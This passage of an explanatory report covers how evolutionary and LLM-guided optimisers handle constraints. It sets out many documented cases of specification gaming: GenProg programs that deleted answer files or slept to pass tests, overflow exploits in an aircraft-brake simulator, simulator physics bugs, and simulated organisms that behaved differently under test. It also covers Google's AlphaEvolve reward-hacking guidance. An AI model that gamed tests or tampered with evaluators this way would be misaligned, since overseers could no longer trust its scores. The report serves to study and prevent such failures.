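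Deb's first rule also closes the bridges, because an infeasible candidate loses to any feasible one. Runarsson and Yao keep them open with a method called stochastic ranking, which lets chance decide which measure counts:

1. List the candidates in random order.
2. Compare the first two. If both are feasible, put the better performer first. If not, rank them by performance with a probability of 45%, and by the size of the breach otherwise.
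3. Do the same for each pair of neighbours down the list.
4. Go through the list again until a complete pass changes nothing, or until the number of passes equals the number of candidates.
5. Use the candidates at the top as parents.

A high-performing infeasible candidate can therefore survive for a while, but the odds are slightly against it. Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 benchmark problems, with 30 runs of each. Setting the probability to zero, which gives nearly the same ranking as Deb's rules, produced worse results on six problems and about equal results on the rest. One of the six has a feasible region made up of separate spheres, where a search that can't pass through infeasible candidates can easily get stuck.

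The weakness of stochastic ranking is its sensitivity to the probability. Raising it from 45% to 47.5% improved the results on most of the problems, but on one problem only 6 of the 30 runs then found a feasible solution. A designer who uses stochastic ranking for a safety limit has to check separately that the final candidate is feasible, because the method can rank an infeasible one first.

Another approach tolerates breaches early in the run and withdraws the tolerance on a timetable. *RDEx-CSOP* (2026) describes a version for candidates that are lists of numbers. It allows breaches up to a threshold, which it recalculates from the current leading candidates. With 100 leading candidates, the threshold starts at their 80th smallest breach. It moves to the 20th smallest halfway through the computing budget and to the third smallest at 80%, then stays at zero for the last fifth of the run.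 The timetable has to suit the problem, because a population that is still far from any good feasible design when the tolerance ends has only a fifth of the budget left to find one.

Some designers *repair* infeasible candidates. In the wet-paint example, moving the "right" in candidate 5 two places later turns it into candidate 7, which avoids the paint. Coello Coello describes a real case in which researchers altered robot paths that hit obstacles so that they went around them. The algorithm can use the repaired version only to calculate a score, or it can also put that version back into the population. Researchers have recommended putting back 5% of repaired candidates for one class of problem and 15% for another.

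Repair works well when it takes little computation, but each problem needs its own repair method, and a poor one can bias the search. Repair is unlikely to make an evolved neural network safe, because the designer would have to know which weights make the network fire at friends and how to change them without damaging the rest of its behaviour.

The last main option is to treat the breach as a second objective. The algorithm then measures performance and breaches separately, and one candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Among the first three controllers in the table, the one that rarely hits friends dominates the aggressive one, because it stops as many attackers and hits fewer friends. The cautious controller also survives, because no other controller has a breach of zero. The designer can now see that never hitting a friend means stopping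 15 fewer attackers per mission.

However, part of the search goes to compromises that nobody would deploy, and somebody still has to choose among the survivors. Runarsson and Yao doubt that the problem becomes easier, since the designer has to balance the objectives either way. Unrecorded breaches are especially harmful here. The controller in the last row of the table stops 95 attackers with no recorded hits, so it dominates the other three and the cautious design disappears from the list of choices.

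Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From penalty function to learning-driven*, survey how constraints are handled in problems with several objectives. They describe a shift from penalties to techniques that learn how to direct the search, some of which use deep learning or transfer knowledge between tasks. The older methods are still in use, and *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) notes that they remain effective when the constraints have a fairly simple structure. But they add all the breaches into one total and so ignore how the constraints interact, which newer methods try to take into account. These advances help a search find better feasible designs, but "feasible" still means that the designer's formula gives a value of zero or less.

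### Google's advice for AlphaEvolve

In AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs, a language model writes the changes to each candidate program. *Reward hacking prevention*, a page in Google Cloud's instructions for AlphaEvolve users, lists "constraint penalty ignoring" as a risk. If the score is performance minus a weighted penalty, AlphaEvolve may produce programs that score higher by ignoring the constraint, as the aggressive controller does when the weight is below 30. Google considers the problem worth a warning, but the page gives no figures for how often it happens.

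The first remedy is to increase the penalty weight substantially. This works for breaches that the evaluator records if, as the arithmetic above shows, the weight is more than the largest possible gain divided by the smallest breach the evaluator can record.

If the behaviour continues, Google Cloud suggests stating in the problem description that solutions which violate the constraint are invalid whatever their score. This would have no effect on an ordinary genetic algorithm, because its mutations are random. In AlphaEvolve, it may lead the language model to propose fewer infeasible programs, but it does not change how programs are scored. An infeasible program still wins if the penalty is too small, so the instruction can supplement a rule in the evaluator but cannot replace it.

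Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a stronger remedy, which is to keep correctness and feasibility out of the reward and treat them as a hard gate, so that a wrong or infeasible program gets a failure score however fast or efficient it is. It calls this the "primary defense" against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* seems to recommend the opposite. It advises users to express even hard constraints as soft penalties based on how close a program is to being feasible, because a plain pass or fail gives the search too little information. For example, a program that passes four tests out of five should get 0.8 rather than be discarded.

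Partial credit is dangerous if the evaluator adds it to the performance score. Suppose a correct program gets 1.0 for its tests and 0.1 for speed, while a faulty one gets 0.8 for its tests and 0.5 for speed. The faulty program then has the higher total, 1.3 to 1.1.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* largely resolves the conflict by putting the checks in order. A program that fails basic checks, such as syntax and security, gets an enormous flat penalty, for example minus a trillion. A program that passes them goes on to functional tests and gets a penalty based on the share it passes. Only a correct program reaches the performance tests. The result is much like Deb's rules, since infeasible programs are ranked by how nearly correct they are and only feasible ones by performance. This is the most convincing remedy in the guidance, because it gives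 the search a direction without letting speed offset a fault. The user should still refuse to deploy a winner that has failed any test, since a run may end before it finds a correct program.

All three stages depend on the tests the user has written. Google Cloud also tells users to validate winning programs on data not used in the search, which can expose some breaches those tests miss.

### What a clean record secures

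With a hard gate and a check on the final candidate, a designer can be sure only that the evaluator recorded no breach in the cases it ran. This is better than a penalty that is too small, but it doesn't guarantee what the designer wants, which is that the candidate will never actually breach the limit in any case that arises.

Runarsson and Yao's results include a harmless example of a search breaking a constraint without the breach being recorded. Some of their test problems require two quantities to be exactly equal, which a search that works by random changes can hardly ever achieve, so they accepted any solution within a very small tolerance. In one of these problems, the lowest value that any true solution can reach is 5126.498, but their best result was 5126.497. The search could go below the true minimum because it optimised within the encoded constraint, which the tolerance made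 slightly looser than the intended one.

A recent experiment shows how instructions with a perfect record can fail on new cases. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) used language-model-guided evolution to improve the written instructions of an AI agent that sorts security alerts at a large company. The agent dismisses harmless alerts and passes the rest to human analysts. The hard constraint was that it must not dismiss any alert the analysts had treated as a threat. The system repeatedly filtered out instructions that failed this test, and if none had passed by the end of the run, all the alerts would have gone to the analysts.

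Chen and colleagues chose a gate rather than a penalty because a single edit to a text can make the number of missed threats jump, which they say makes a penalty weight impossible to calibrate. Their results do not test this claim, because they compared their system with methods that optimise accuracy and not with a version of it that used a penalty.

The evolved instructions met the constraint on 100 past alerts of each of the four types. Chen and colleagues then tried them on 150 later alerts of each type. For three types, the agent again missed no threats. Its accuracy on one of these fell from 91% to 54%, but all the errors were harmless alerts that it passed on unnecessarily. For the fourth type, suspicious programs running on the company's computers, the agent caught only 81% of the threats on average, missing about 12 of 60 per run.

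ACE, a rival method, has no such constraint, but in two of its three runs on the fourth type it produced some instructions that missed no threats among the 100 past alerts. Chen and colleagues tried the most accurate of these instructions on the later alerts, where the instructions caught 57.5% of the threats. Both systems had produced instructions with a perfect record on the past alerts, so that record could not show that one set would miss about twice as many later threats as the other.

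Chen and colleagues accept that a perfect record on past alerts cannot guarantee one on future alerts. In their design, staff check samples of the alerts that the agent has dismissed. If they find a threat that the agent has already let through, a new round of evolution begins on recent data.

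## Which written goals and limits have evolved systems got round in experiments?

Evolved systems have got round scores meant to reward walking and jumping, tests meant to show that a program works, and at least two explicit limits. In most of these experiments, the successful candidate followed the rule as coded but defeated its purpose, like the missile battery in the air-defence example that never sends a query. In a few cases evolution overcame a restriction on the machine, and in a few others a candidate exploited or damaged the evaluator.

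### Where the cases come from

Most of the well-documented cases come from one collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, its lead authors, asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for people who evolve programs, robots and simulated organisms. They received 90 submissions and published 32, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. The people who submitted the published anecdotes became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand.

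Lehman and colleagues had to ask for the stories because papers rarely contain them. When an evolved system gets round an experiment's goal or limits, the researchers usually fix the fault, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. If they mention the original result at all, it is as a story in the lab or comic relief in a conference talk.

Many of the anecdotes do not involve evasion. The collection groups them under 27 headings, some with several anecdotes. Five headings concern fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, and six concern faults in software or hardware. The other 16 concern solutions that went beyond what the researchers expected or resembled something in biology.

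### Candidates that kept the rule and defeated its purpose

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement, and scored each creature by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. The early winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some turned a somersault as they landed, which kept them moving a little longer.

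Falling scores well because the formula counts any movement along the ground. If a 10-metre pole topples, its centre ends up about 5 metres from where it started, an average of 0.5 metres per second over the ten seconds. A mutation that makes the pole taller raises the score at once, whereas walking requires several joints to work together. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle under gravity before scoring began. Towers fell during that time, so falling added nothing to their scores, and evolution went on to produce creatures that moved under their own power.

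Peter Krcah, who built on this work, tried to evolve jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower. The tower's centre of gravity was high from the start, so it scored well without moving.

To exclude towers, Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times as well as before, but Krcah watched them and saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks at the top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air as it turned over.

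Under both formulas, a longer body can earn a higher score without a better jump. A third formula might measure how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting height. That would exclude the tower and the falling pole, but a long creature that started lying down could score by standing up.

Software tests have similar gaps. GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty programs. The user supplies a program and a set of tests, and GenProg evolves altered versions of the program, scoring each by the tests it passes. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's developers, describes several "repairs" that passed their tests but were useless or harmful.

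| Purpose of the test | What the test checked | What GenProg produced |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a program sorts numbers | The output is in order | A program that always returns an empty list |
| Close a security hole in a web server and keep the server working | The attack fails and five ordinary requests succeed | A server without the feature that contained the hole |
| Stop programs that would run forever | The program stays under a limit on processor time | A program that sleeps forever |
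| Show that a program's output is correct | The output matches a file of correct answers | A program that deletes the file and outputs nothing |
| Show that a program works | The test software reports a pass | A program that always crashes, which the test software misread as a pass |

An empty list passes the first test because it contains nothing out of order. In the second case, the hole was in the code for POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server. None of the five tests depended on POST, so removing that code did not lower the candidate's score.

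The processor limit is the closest of these to a safety rule. A random change to a program can create an infinite loop, and the limit was meant to stop such a program from holding up the search. A sleeping program does no computation, so it stays under the limit, but it still holds up the search because it never finishes.

If the test limits elapsed time instead, a program that does nothing can still pass. Weimer advises anyone writing a test to ask whether an empty program could pass it. Two of the examples are a test that passes any program that finishes within ten seconds and one that passes any output without a particular forbidden text. Many other limits can also be met by doing nothing. A missile battery that never fires obeys the rule "do not attack friendly targets", and it loses only because the score also rewards destroying hostile aircraft.

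Tests can also contain a pattern that the designer never noticed. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learn during their lifetimes which objects are food and which are poison. They changed the edible objects at random in every generation, so that networks could not evolve with the answer built in. The best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensor input. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating every second object, whatever it was. The missile battery that spares aircraft from the south relies on a similar regularity.

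Sometimes designers leave an intended limit out of the code. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system twice as good as designs that an earlier, non-evolutionary method had identified as probably the best possible. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer what lies underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The evolved layouts scored very highly on the fitness function, a standard criterion in geology, but an expert saw chaotic piles of angular rock that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept. Lehman and colleagues suggest that experts leave out such rules because the solutions the rules would exclude are too ridiculous to come to mind.

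A robot that walked on its elbows is a weaker example of this sort. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after it was damaged, so they evolved many different gaits in a simulator in advance. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best candidate in each cell, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm searches for a single best candidate. The grid had six dimensions, one per foot, each measuring the share of time that foot spent on the ground. With five levels per foot, for example, the grid would have 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 cells.

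Cully and colleagues expected the cell in which no foot ever touches the ground to stay empty, but the search filled it. The video showed a robot that had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulator ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial, so the robot's starting position did not count against it.

The elbow walk needed no fix, because "no foot contact" was a cell to fill, and a way of walking without feet is useful to a robot that may lose the use of them. Lehman and colleagues therefore place the story among the legitimate solutions. Whether the same walk counts as an evasion depends only on the purpose of the rule. If somebody had written "no foot contact" to protect a delicate floor, the walk would be an evasion, because the elbows would scrape the floor just as the feet did.

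### Restrictions on the machine

Designers can also try to limit a robot by removing an ability. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to search for controllers that would move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the robot arm learned to grasp the box and even throw it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily.

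Evolution produced a way to grasp the box anyway. The arm first pushed the box towards its base. It then moved the gripper in close and swept it fast across the table. The collision with the box forced the fingers apart, and it lodged between them. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

An earlier robot arm got round a restriction that nobody had intended. In the mid-1990s David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move the arm, called OSCAR-6, to a target in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that its main motor was not working, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it swung its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, which turned the whole robot a little by inertia, and it repeated this until it reached the target.

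These two cases show that removing a command from the representation stops candidates from giving that command, but does not necessarily prevent its effect. If candidates have no command for opening the gripper, the search can still produce one that gets it open another way. A drone with its weapons locked can still fly into another aircraft. To rule out an outcome by restricting the representation, the designer has to rule out every sequence of permitted actions that leads to it.

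### Faults and damage in the evaluator

The deleted file in the GenProg table is a different kind of failure, because that candidate changed the evaluator for everyone. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them and found that they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the files of correct answers when it ran, and the test gave full marks whenever those files were missing. Every other candidate then received full marks too, so the scores could no longer be used to select better programs.

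In the last row of the table, the evaluator was faulty from the start. GenProg's test software and the test software that came with the programming language PHP encoded test results differently, so a certain kind of crash was recorded as a pass. Weimer asks whose fault this would be if a company used the system, since each piece of software might work correctly by itself.

An opponent can also be part of the evaluator. In 1997 a class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on a board of unlimited size. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. Evolution favoured opening with such a move because it won many games. The opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

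### Which constraint does the candidate violate?

There are 14 cases here, excluding the elbow-walking robot. In nine, the candidate satisfied the encoded score or limit but defeated its purpose. In two, it overcame a restriction on the machine, and in three it exploited or damaged the evaluator. Even in these last five, no candidate succeeded by breaking a rule that the evaluator was checking correctly. The gripper never received a command to open, and there was no rule against deleting files. So when people say that an evolved system violated its constraints, they usually mean the constraints its designers intended.

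Most of the rules were also goals, such as speed or height. Only two clear cases in the collection involve an explicit ban: the limit on processor time, and a ban on faster reproduction, which simulated organisms evaded by behaving differently under test. The record therefore contains much more evidence about badly encoded goals than about badly encoded limits. The evidence about goals is still relevant to limits, because a genetic algorithm receives both as effects on the score.

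### Surprises that were good solutions

Some results that look like cheating turn out to be valid solutions. Babak Hodjat tested a computing platform on a standard problem in which a program must learn to forward the right one of several input signals. The evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to be correct. Hodjat's team suspected a scoring error, but when they ran one of the solutions on every possible input, it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it used the order in which the software evaluates them.

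Professional designers told Peter Bentley in the 1990s that a computer could not invent even something as simple as a table. Bentley evolved tables by giving each design separate scores for qualities such as a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. The search produced several workable designs, including the familiar one with four legs. Somebody built one of the tables, and it was still in use almost two decades later.

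A program repair that deletes code may still be acceptable. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's developers, describes a GenProg repair that stopped an attack on OpenLDAP, a directory server, by removing a faulty loop that handled very large request tags. The server could then accept only tags up to 127, but it defines just 30 tags, so in practice it behaved exactly as it did with the human programmers' repair.

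In another test, GenProg closed a security hole in a web server by disabling one kind of text replacement. The developers replayed 12,000 past requests of the relevant type, and the share of answers that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Like the repair that removed POST, this one disabled a feature, and whether it is a good repair depends on what the server's users need.

### How much the stories prove

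These accounts come from the people who ran the experiments, and Weimer described the GenProg cases five years before the collection appeared. Together, the accounts show that evolution has got round written goals or limits in settings as different as lens design and program repair.

Le Goues and colleagues give a general argument about software that does not depend on anecdotes. Because tests cover only part of what a program should do, someone can always write a program that passes them without meeting the full specification, most of which is unwritten. Researchers call this overfitting, and it has become a major topic in program repair. Newer repair tools that use machine learning still rely on tests.

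The collection can't show how often evolution surprises researchers. People sent in stories because they were surprising, the editors picked about a third of them, and nobody counted the experiments in which evolution did what the researchers wanted. There might be ten of those experiments for each story, or a thousand. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution probably surprises researchers most often when they select for something other than what they meant to. This is an informed judgement about which surprises are most common, but it doesn't establish how often surprises occur. They propose surveying researchers to find out.

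The bias also runs in the other direction. Researchers tend to publish only the final, successful experiment and leave out the exploits they fixed along the way, so exploits look rarer in the ordinary literature than they are. The collection also contains only exploits that somebody noticed.

One alarming story is hearsay, which is much weaker evidence. AI Incident Database's *Tales from the Trenches* (2016) reproduces a comment from Lobsters, an online forum for programmers. The commenter had heard the story from a professor who had worked at NASA. In the story, a team used a genetic algorithm to share out food, water and electricity among three astronauts, and scored each plan by how long at least one of them survived. The results rose gradually from 300 days to 375, then jumped to about 900. The winning plan gave no food or water to two of the astronauts and kept everything for the third.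 When the team required all three to survive, the result fell to 350 days.

Supplies that keep three people alive for 375 days would last one person 1,125 days, so a single survivor could plausibly last 900. But the comment includes no researcher's name, date or paper, and it appears in the AI Incident Database under an unrelated entry about a program that classified pictures of tanks. Although the story clearly illustrates a badly chosen score, it is poor evidence that the event took place.

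*Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian, 2001) describes experiments at NASA's Johnson Space Center that used a genetic algorithm to control a simplified simulation of life support for a crew of four. Each candidate was a string of 11 bits that set the energy for producing air, water and food, the crew's level of activity, and whether to draw on each of three stores. In one version, the score depended on how long the mission lasted. The mission ended if, for example, clean air stayed below 0.25 units per person for more than three time steps, each representing about an hour.

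At first the algorithm chose a single setting for the whole mission, which lasted 31 steps. With a simple policy of using up the stores first, the mission lasted 56 steps. Kortenkamp and colleagues then let each candidate specify a sequence of settings, which the simulation repeated until the mission ended. With the best sequence, the mission lasted 702 steps. That sequence let the flow of air and water fall very low and then released a pulse from the stores, first of water and then of air, repeating this until the stores ran out.

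This result shows the same sudden jump as the story, but no crew member starved in the simulation. It treated the crew as one unit, and no bit in the string could favour one member over another. Evolution did find a solution that kept the crew close to the encoded limit on air and water. A real crew might not tolerate that, but the simulation had no rule about comfort or health above the limit. Kortenkamp and colleagues presented the result as a success in a deliberately simple model and planned a more realistic one.

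A later NASA simulation comes closer to the professor's story in one respect. In *Simulating Advanced Life Support Systems for Integrated Controls Research*, Kortenkamp and Bell (2003) let a genetic algorithm choose a mission's starting conditions, including the size of the crew, and again scored the results by how long the mission lasted. A smaller crew is an obvious way to make supplies last, but Kortenkamp and Bell report only the missions' lengths and do not mention starvation. Nothing connects either experiment to the professor's story.

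### Is it enough to keep patching?

The researchers usually fixed the problem, which is a reason for optimism. Sims's creatures stopped falling over once they had to settle before the test began. When Ellefsen and colleagues put the food and poison in random order, the trick of alternating no longer worked. One extra test led to a high-quality repair for the web server that had lost its POST feature, and more tests improved the repair of the sorting program. Lehman and colleagues report that in all their GenProg stories, changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour eventually led to working repairs.

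On this view, an exploit is a useful discovery that takes little effort to find. It shows the designer a gap in the specification, which leads to a better next version. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers also develop better intuitions with experience about how evolution will respond to a score, although even experienced researchers sometimes get comical results when they start on a new problem.

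But patching does not always work. Krcah's first patch was immediately followed by a second exploit. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with a well-tested model of the forces between atoms that the physicists supplied. The search returned an arrangement with every atom at the same point in space, which is impossible but has a very low energy in the model. The physicists changed the model to forbid this. The next result scored extremely well but broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

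Patching also depends on being able to fail safely. Lehman, writing alone in 2019, observes that fitness functions in simulation often go through many rounds of debugging "with no real danger or cost" beyond wasted time and computation. If a robot evolves in an office among people, even the first version of its fitness function must not lead to harm. Designers can keep debugging a simulated controller until they are ready to use it, but a flaw that first appears in service has already done its damage by the time they learn of it.

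A patch also removes only the exploit that prompted it. If the next run produces a sensible-looking winner, the designer still doesn't know whether another gap remains. Most of the exploits in the collection were easy to recognise once somebody looked, because a creature was falling over or a list was empty. Subtler exploits would give the designer less reason to patch the system and run it again.

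GenProg only edited software, but its candidates were real programs running on real computers, and some had effects outside the experiment. Some shut down the program that had launched them. Others used so much memory that the operating system began closing programs at random, including GenProg. Some sent the developers so many emails that Amazon, whose cloud service the developers were using, warned them that they looked like spammers. Weimer lists these cases under sandboxing, which means running each candidate in a sealed-off environment where its mistakes cannot affect anything else.

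## What goes wrong when a limit is checked only in a simulator?

Engineers usually evolve controllers in a simulator, where trials are cheap and harm nobody. But the simulator also supplies the measurements used to check the limits. If it calculates a force or distance wrongly, the check on that value is wrong too, and selection favours the candidates that gain most from the error.

### Why selection finds the errors

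The score that a genetic algorithm sees has two parts:

*recorded score = true score + simulator's error*

Suppose a simulator scores 999 out of 1,000 controllers correctly, and the best of them gets 60. It gives the last one 75, when the correct score is 10. The average error is only 0.065 points, and a designer who checked a few controllers at random would probably find no error. But the algorithm selects for high scores, so it picks the one controller that the simulator scored wrongly and fills the next generation with its offspring.

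*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys how controllers trained in simulation perform on real robots. It points out that no simulator is perfect and a controller can do very well in simulation just by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. It defines a controller's *performance gap* as the difference between its average score in simulation and its average score in reality. In the example, the simulator is almost always right, but the winner has a performance gap of 65 points.

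### An aircraft brake with a perfect safety record

In the late 1990s Robert Feldt, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used genetic programming to evolve software that stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer controls the brakes on the drums. As Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, explains, the evolved program sets a new brake pressure for every 10 metres of cable, and it had to respect four limits:

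- The aircraft must stop within 335 metres.
- The force in the cable must not exceed 360 kilonewtons.
- The pilot must not experience a deceleration of more than 2.8g, or 2.8 times the acceleration due to gravity.
- The force on the aircraft's hook must not exceed what its structure can bear.

A simulator calculated the forces and the stopping distance, and the evaluator turned them into penalties. A program's fitness was the sum of its penalties over 25 simulated landings, so a perfect program scored zero. Feldt designed the penalties carefully. For example, a program that overran the runway received 80% of the maximum penalty for overrunning, plus up to another 20% depending on how fast the aircraft was still moving. Programs that almost stopped the aircraft therefore ranked above those that barely braked.

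Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, report that the programs braked so hard that the force was too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. The evaluator therefore recorded no strain on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot. Braking that hard on a real runway would be disastrous.

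An earlier account differs in the details. In *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, Feldt (2002) writes that the programs returned "not a number" (NaN), a value computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. The simulator mishandled this value and stopped the aircraft without using any energy.

The two accounts may describe the same fault. The experiment ran in the programming language Java, where a decimal number too large to store becomes "infinity". Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, and converting NaN to a whole number gives zero. NaN can also pass a simple limit check because it is never greater than any number, so the instruction "if the force is greater than 360, add a penalty" adds nothing when the force is NaN.

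In the air-defence example, the evaluator correctly measured something other than what the engineers cared about. Feldt's evaluator was meant to measure the right forces and compare them with the right limits, but the measurement failed for the most dangerous or meaningless commands, so a heavier penalty would have made no difference.

Two extra checks could have caught this. The evaluator could count any infinite or undefined value as a failure. It could also reject results that are too good to be true. To stop an aircraft from speed *v* within distance *d*, the deceleration must at some point reach at least

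*v² / 2d*

An aircraft that lands at 100 metres per second and stops within 335 metres must reach a peak deceleration of at least 14.9 metres per second squared, or about 1.5g. A successful stop with no deceleration is therefore impossible. The evaluator could flag any peak below 1.5g as well as any above 2.8g, though designers rarely think to set a minimum for a quantity they want to keep low.

Feldt noticed the problem because the exploit was so effective that it soon spread through the whole population. Feldt found the fault by tracing one simulated landing, then fixed it, reviewed the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment. In the published results, the best of 80 programs still broke a limit in 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the worst did so in 3,609. The task was much harder than the first scores had suggested. The 1998 paper calls the evaluator a "single point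 of failure" because it judges every program.

The repaired simulator still left out the inertia of the hydraulic system and the way stretch in the tape makes an aircraft oscillate. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, reports on a larger set of 400 programs, none of which exceeded the limit on the cable. The paper suggests that the cable may be stronger than it needs to be, and that developers could propose a weaker and cheaper one to the client. But a stretching tape can make the force surge, which the simulator could not show. The results are a reason to investigate the cable, which is roughly how Feldt uses them, but they are not enough to justify weakening it.

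### Limits that the simulated physics is supposed to enforce

Designers also rely on limits they never write down. They don't add a penalty for creating energy from nothing or walking up a vertical wall, because the simulated physics is supposed to make both impossible.

Karl Sims, whose simulated creatures fell over instead of walking, also had trouble when he selected them for swimming. His simulator first used the Euler method, which advances time in small steps and treats speed and forces as constant during each step. This works well for slow movements, but errors build up with fast ones.

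A weight on a spring shows how much the speed of oscillation matters. At each step, the Euler method multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (*ωh*)², where *h* is the length of the step in seconds and *ω* measures how fast the weight oscillates. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a slow oscillation (*ω* = 1) gains about 1% in energy per second. A fast one (*ω* = 20, or about three swings per second) gains 4% per step, which multiplies its energy by about 50 every second.

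Some of Sims's creatures exploited this kind of error by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. When he selected for jumping, creatures exploited a fault in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air if two corners of its body touched in a certain way. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's creatures evolved realistic ways of moving after he patched these faults.

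*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) describes simulated soft robots built from small cells. Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a related problem with these robots. To save computing time, their simulator used long time steps for robots with few cells and short ones for robots with many. Evolution produced robots with so few cells, and therefore such long time steps, that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a strong corrective force, and the added energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum size for the robots and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

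These robots affected the precision of their own test, and the same can happen with any limit that the evaluator checks at intervals. Suppose a simulator records a drone's position every tenth of a second, and the drone must not enter a strip of land 3 metres wide. At 20 metres per second, the drone moves 2 metres between checks, so the simulator records every crossing. At 50 metres per second, it moves 5 metres between checks, so the simulator misses two crossings in five on average. Selection would then favour drones that break the rule at high speed.

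The video game NERO, released in 2005, evolves robot soldiers while people play. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go round obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known fault in the commercial game engine and let them walk up the walls. Only the walls enforced the limit, so nothing recorded a breach when the robots climbed them.

The largest jump in score came from the Atari game Q\*bert, in which a character hops between platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an evolution strategy to train neural networks on eight Atari games. In each generation, 798 altered copies of a network played one game each, and the best 50 determined the next network. One run revealed a previously unknown bug. After the character completed the first level in a particular way, the platforms blinked and the score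 rose rapidly, but the game did not move on. This raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The game's counter goes only to 99,999, so it restarted from zero many times.

The points count in the real game too, so the bug was not a difference between simulation and reality. But the case does show that software can still have exploitable faults after long use. People had played versions of Q\*bert for decades before an evolutionary algorithm found the bug in a ten-hour run on 400 processors.

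Evolved designs do not always depend on such errors. Lipson's *Challenges and Opportunities in Soft Robotics* shows an evolved soft robot, built from foam, whose movements closely matched the simulation. As with badly written goals, we cannot tell from the anecdotes how often evolved designs depend on these errors.

### Evolving on the real hardware

Designers can avoid simulator errors by evolving a system on real hardware. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a chip whose internal connections a computer can rewrite. The circuits had to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations one did this perfectly.

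The circuit was very unlike anything an engineer would design. It worked only at the temperatures in Thompson's laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson switched off the parts not connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, the circuit performed worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a subtle electromagnetic influence between the parts.

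Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported another dependency of this kind in 2002. They were evolving transistor circuits that were supposed to oscillate by themselves. Some of the successful circuits instead worked as radios, producing an oscillating output by picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

In both experiments, the circuits did what the test required, but only under conditions that nobody had specified, such as a certain temperature or a computer in the room. A safety cut-off evolved in this way could pass every bench test and then fail in a warmer building or on the next chip from the same factory. The designer could score each candidate on several chips and at several temperatures, but would first have to realise that both matter.

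Evolving on a physical robot also brings back the expense and danger that simulation avoids. A breach on a real robot is the accident that the limit was supposed to prevent, rather than a loss of a few points as in simulation.

### Noise, variety and tests on the real robot

Most researchers therefore keep the simulator and try to stop candidates from relying on its errors. The oldest remedy is to add random noise, for example to the sensor readings, so that controllers that tolerate small differences do better than those that depend on exact readings. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (Sofge, Potter and colleagues, 2003) describes early work by John Grefenstette and others, who found that too much noise was better than too little.

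Nick Jakobi and colleagues later found that too much noise is also harmful, because controllers can evolve to rely on it. Suppose a robot has to get out of a corner where two walls give it equal readings. Heavy simulated noise will eventually turn it to one side, so a controller with no method of escape can still score well. A real robot with steadier sensors would stay stuck.

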